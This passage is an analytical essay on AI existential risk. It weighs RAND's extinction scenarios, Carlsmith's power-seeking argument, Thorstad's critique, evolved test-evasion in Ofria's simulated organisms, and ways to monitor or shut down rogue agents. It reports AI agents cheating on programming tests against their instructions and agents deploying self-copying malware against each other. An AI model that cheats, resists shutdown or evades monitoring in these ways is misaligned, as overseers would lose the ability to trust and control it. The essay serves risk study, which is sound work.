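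The last scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere for people to live. Industry would be very unlikely to release that much by accident. It now emits roughly 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of these gases, and at that rate would take more than 30,000 years to emit 300 million tonnes.

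Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless some actor intended it. The report adds that an actor could combine methods, such as launching nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

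This is good evidence that extinction by these three routes would require an agent, either an AI or a person using one. It is weaker evidence about replicators, because the four requirements describe a planner that starts out inside a computer. A replicator that lived off the biosphere would carry its own machinery and need no objective, accomplices or human maintenance. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, the bacteria could persist in soil and water and infect isolated groups without anyone's direction.

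The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI could take control without killing everyone. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace. This is a fair criticism of the RAND study, which counted only extinction, but it makes only agents look more dangerous, because people cannot surrender to a replicator such as grey goo.

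### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the concern about adapting opponents into an argument with six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
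| Some of these systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The argument requires agency. The systems must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model must be detailed enough to include what they would gain from having power over people. A forest fire doesn't qualify, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan without using it to pursue anything. AlphaGo, the Go program, does plan, but it doesn't qualify either, because its model covers only the game.

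Carlsmith's argument can succeed even if capable systems never become fully rational. It doesn't assume that the AI maximises expected utility, or that its goals are simple or constant. The AI's beliefs about power have to be reasonably accurate, but it could be wrong about much else, so the argument would also cover Krueger's biased superintelligence.

### Thorstad's criticism

The premises about power-seeking rely on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad replies that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument depends on what he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide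 range of intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support part of this mathematically. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Suppose a patient agent can either be switched off for ever, which is one outcome, or stay on and settle into any of nine others. With the rewards shuffled at random among the ten outcomes, being off will be best only one time in ten. They concluded that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they would also gather resources at others' expense.

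Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland contains 91 harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, 91 of every 100 shuffles would now send the agent there. If real agents would behave like this, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if real agents would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, counting outcomes is little help in predicting what they will do.

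He also objects to the shuffling. Swapping two numbers in the description of a man who helps an old lady across the street could turn it into the description of a man who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean the man who helped her nearly became a robber. Developers train AI towards particular goals, and the theorem doesn't account for that training.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad calls a related difficulty the "wise fool problem". Many arguments assume an AI clever enough to overthrow humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm.

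That answer shows that the model understands the reason, but not that it would act on that reason. Most agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, although their instructions forbade cheating. Cheating in a programming test is very different from overthrowing humanity, but it shows that a system can know a rule and still break it.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs, because his fourth premise is about *some* of the systems that people use, not most. If one in a thousand sought power on a large scale, the outcome would depend on whether people and the other 999 could stop it. Thorstad's criticism is effective against the theorem and against confident claims that nearly any advanced AI would try to take over, but it is weaker against the worry that a few might.

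The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current AI systems could not make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). They would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These are mostly the abilities of an opponent that adapts, so this assessment could change quickly as agents improve.

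### If the power-seeking argument fails

Thorstad describes power-seeking as one of the two central arguments for existential risk from AI. The other is that AI will improve itself until its intelligence explodes, which he has also criticised. But Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Suppose the risk from power-seeking is 10% and the risk from everything else AI might cause is an independent 2%, which makes the total 11.8%. If Thorstad's criticism reduced the first figure to 1%, the total would fall to about 3%, but the 2% would be unchanged. That 2% includes cases in which people use AI to cause extinction on purpose, and so supply the intent that RAND thought necessary.

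A mindless process might end humanity if it could overcome the human response, and one way to do that is to adapt. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

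No organism understood that it was in a test. Selection can therefore get round a countermeasure without any organism understanding it, but only if some variants survive, and it can't prepare for a countermeasure in advance.

A replicator might also spread too fast for anyone to respond. Carlsmith's point that a system can do only as much harm as its existing power allows is less reassuring when the system's numbers keep doubling. If people need ten days to respond, a population that doubles every three days will have grown tenfold by then, while one that doubles every six hours could have grown a trillionfold. But speed isn't enough if the replicator can spread only to a limited set of targets. Slammer infected most of the computers vulnerable to it before anyone could react, but it couldn't spread to computers without the vulnerability.

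A process can kill survivors without hunting for them if it destroys something they all need. The calculation with 1,000 groups assumed that each had a separate chance of escaping, but the groups would tend to die together if crops failed everywhere or the whole planet became too hot. Even if a few thousand people lived on, a process that kept most farmland barren for good could stop them from rebuilding civilisation.

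A mindless process could end humanity in these ways, but no known replicator has all the speed, reach and lethality needed. Mirror bacteria are the most plausible candidate, but the evidence on them is unsettled.

### Danger from power and from accumulated harm

Alex Flint, who defined optimisation without assuming an agent, also argued for worrying about AI without assuming it is an agent. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) points out that every powerful system people have built, from the courts to Google's search engine, would stop working if all the people in it left. People can't improve human minds by trial and error as they improve aircraft, so the human part of every such system has stayed much the same. AI may soon run powerful systems without people, and developers could then improve every part. Humans would gain a lot of power within years or decades, whether or not they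 eventually lost control.

Existential risk has grown along with human power over the past few thousand years, so Flint expects another rapid gain in power to increase it by default, much as suddenly giving a teenager control over the physical world would probably go badly. He also sees little sign of restraint, because companies appear to introduce AI about as fast as ordinary economic incentives would lead them to.

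The historical trend depends heavily on a few inventions, especially nuclear weapons. Power has also brought protection, such as vaccines and searches for dangerous asteroids. Flint's argument is a reason to pay attention to AI, as he intended, but we can't tell from it how large the risk is.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence overwhelms humanity, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her example of the accumulative kind, set in 2040, fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has damaged trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash,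 riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The earlier harms matter because they can make an unrecoverable crisis far more likely. Suppose that recovery becomes impossible only if five safeguards, such as food reserves, emergency power and working governments, all fail. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing in a crisis, all five fail in one crisis in 100,000 on average. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50%, all five fail in one crisis in 32.

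Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that none was as interconnected as today's, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies worldwide. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and on RAND's figures even a tiny surviving population might be able to start again.

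Flint's and Kasirzadeh's arguments don't require a single AI opponent that adapts, and neither do the accounts of gradual loss of control to automated firms and governments. But both arguments still involve agents, since people misuse their new power in Flint's argument, and hackers and armies do much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's story.

### Does the possibility change any decision?

Shah's objection to Krueger was more practical. He argued that developers are trying to build intelligence, not replicators, so intelligence is the main thing to worry about. He said the mere possibility of another threat wouldn't change what he did unless someone identified a specific one.

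Krueger answered that developers are aiming for more than intelligence. Companies want systems that are as competitive as possible at narrow, profitable tasks, which rewards many different abilities. His other replies were about accidental replicators and about systems that look "benign", which he thought people should trust less.

In 2019 Krueger had no example of an accidental replicator. There is now a minor one. Claude agents that were only supposed to translate a program used self-copying malware against each other. The malware was no threat to humanity, and it took intelligent agents to produce it, which fits Shah's view that intelligence is the main worry. But a developer who checked only whether the agents' goals were harmless would have missed the malware.

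The response to mirror bacteria supports Shah's other point. Once scientists had described a specific organism and explained how it might kill people, funders and governments began to change their policies. A general warning about unknown replicators could hardly have done that. It can still justify precautions that work against many threats, such as fixing security flaws, storing food and watching for unusual growth. It could also lead developers to test whether copies of a system that seems to have no goals, or of anything it produces, would keep spreading if nobody intervened.

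Shah's objection is therefore a good reason to spend little effort on unspecified replicators, but it doesn't justify assuming that a system is safe because it isn't an agent.

### What prevention would take

The kind of threat affects which safeguards would work.

| | Mindless replicator | Accumulating harms | Power-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to monitor | Attempts to build one, and early growth | Many sectors, and how problems in one affect others | Abilities, goals and signs of deception |
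| Does deterrence work? | Only on the people who might build it | Yes, on firms and governments | Possibly, if people control something it wants |
| Does shutdown work? | Only if it reaches nearly every copy | Only while people can manage without the systems | Only before the agent can prevent it or copy itself elsewhere |
| How much must people do before release? | Nearly everything | Less, because they can correct early mistakes | Nearly everything |

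Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. She also recommends that separate bodies watch different sectors for accumulating harms and share what they find, as financial regulators do. For threats that spread, *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Such models describe growth and competition, so they can apply to things that have no goals.

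An agent is harder to monitor because it may behave well only when watched. Carlsmith points out that planes and nuclear plants never try to look safer than they are. Pathogens don't either, so laboratory tests of them are more trustworthy. However, Ofria's organisms show that selection can produce something similar to deception.

People can also protect themselves from an agent by changing its incentives, which Carlsmith distinguishes from limiting its options. An employer limits a contractor's options by not giving him access to the company's bank account, and the law makes stealing less attractive by punishing it. Grey goo has no incentives, so people could only limit what it was able to do. However, both methods become less reliable as an agent gets better at breaking into accounts and avoiding detection.

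People may have no good way to stop a threat once it has spread, even if they know what it is. Vermeer examined technical options for fighting a rogue AI that had spread around the world, and concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable. Measures drastic enough to slow it down would also severely disrupt essential services. He considered specialised programs, including "digital vermin", that might attack it more precisely, but these are speculative and could themselves get out of control. In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants advised the US president during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to establish who or what was responsible. Governments would have to do most of their preparation before such an attack, because they would have little time during it.

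Carlsmith thinks the best comparison for a powerful, misaligned agent is an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by learning from crashes, but nobody could learn that way from releasing the virus. A building that stored it should withstand even a nuclear attack, and Carlsmith advises never creating it. The same applies to a mindless replicator that could spread everywhere. When harms accumulate, people can learn from early failures, as long as they act before they come to depend on the systems that cause those harms.
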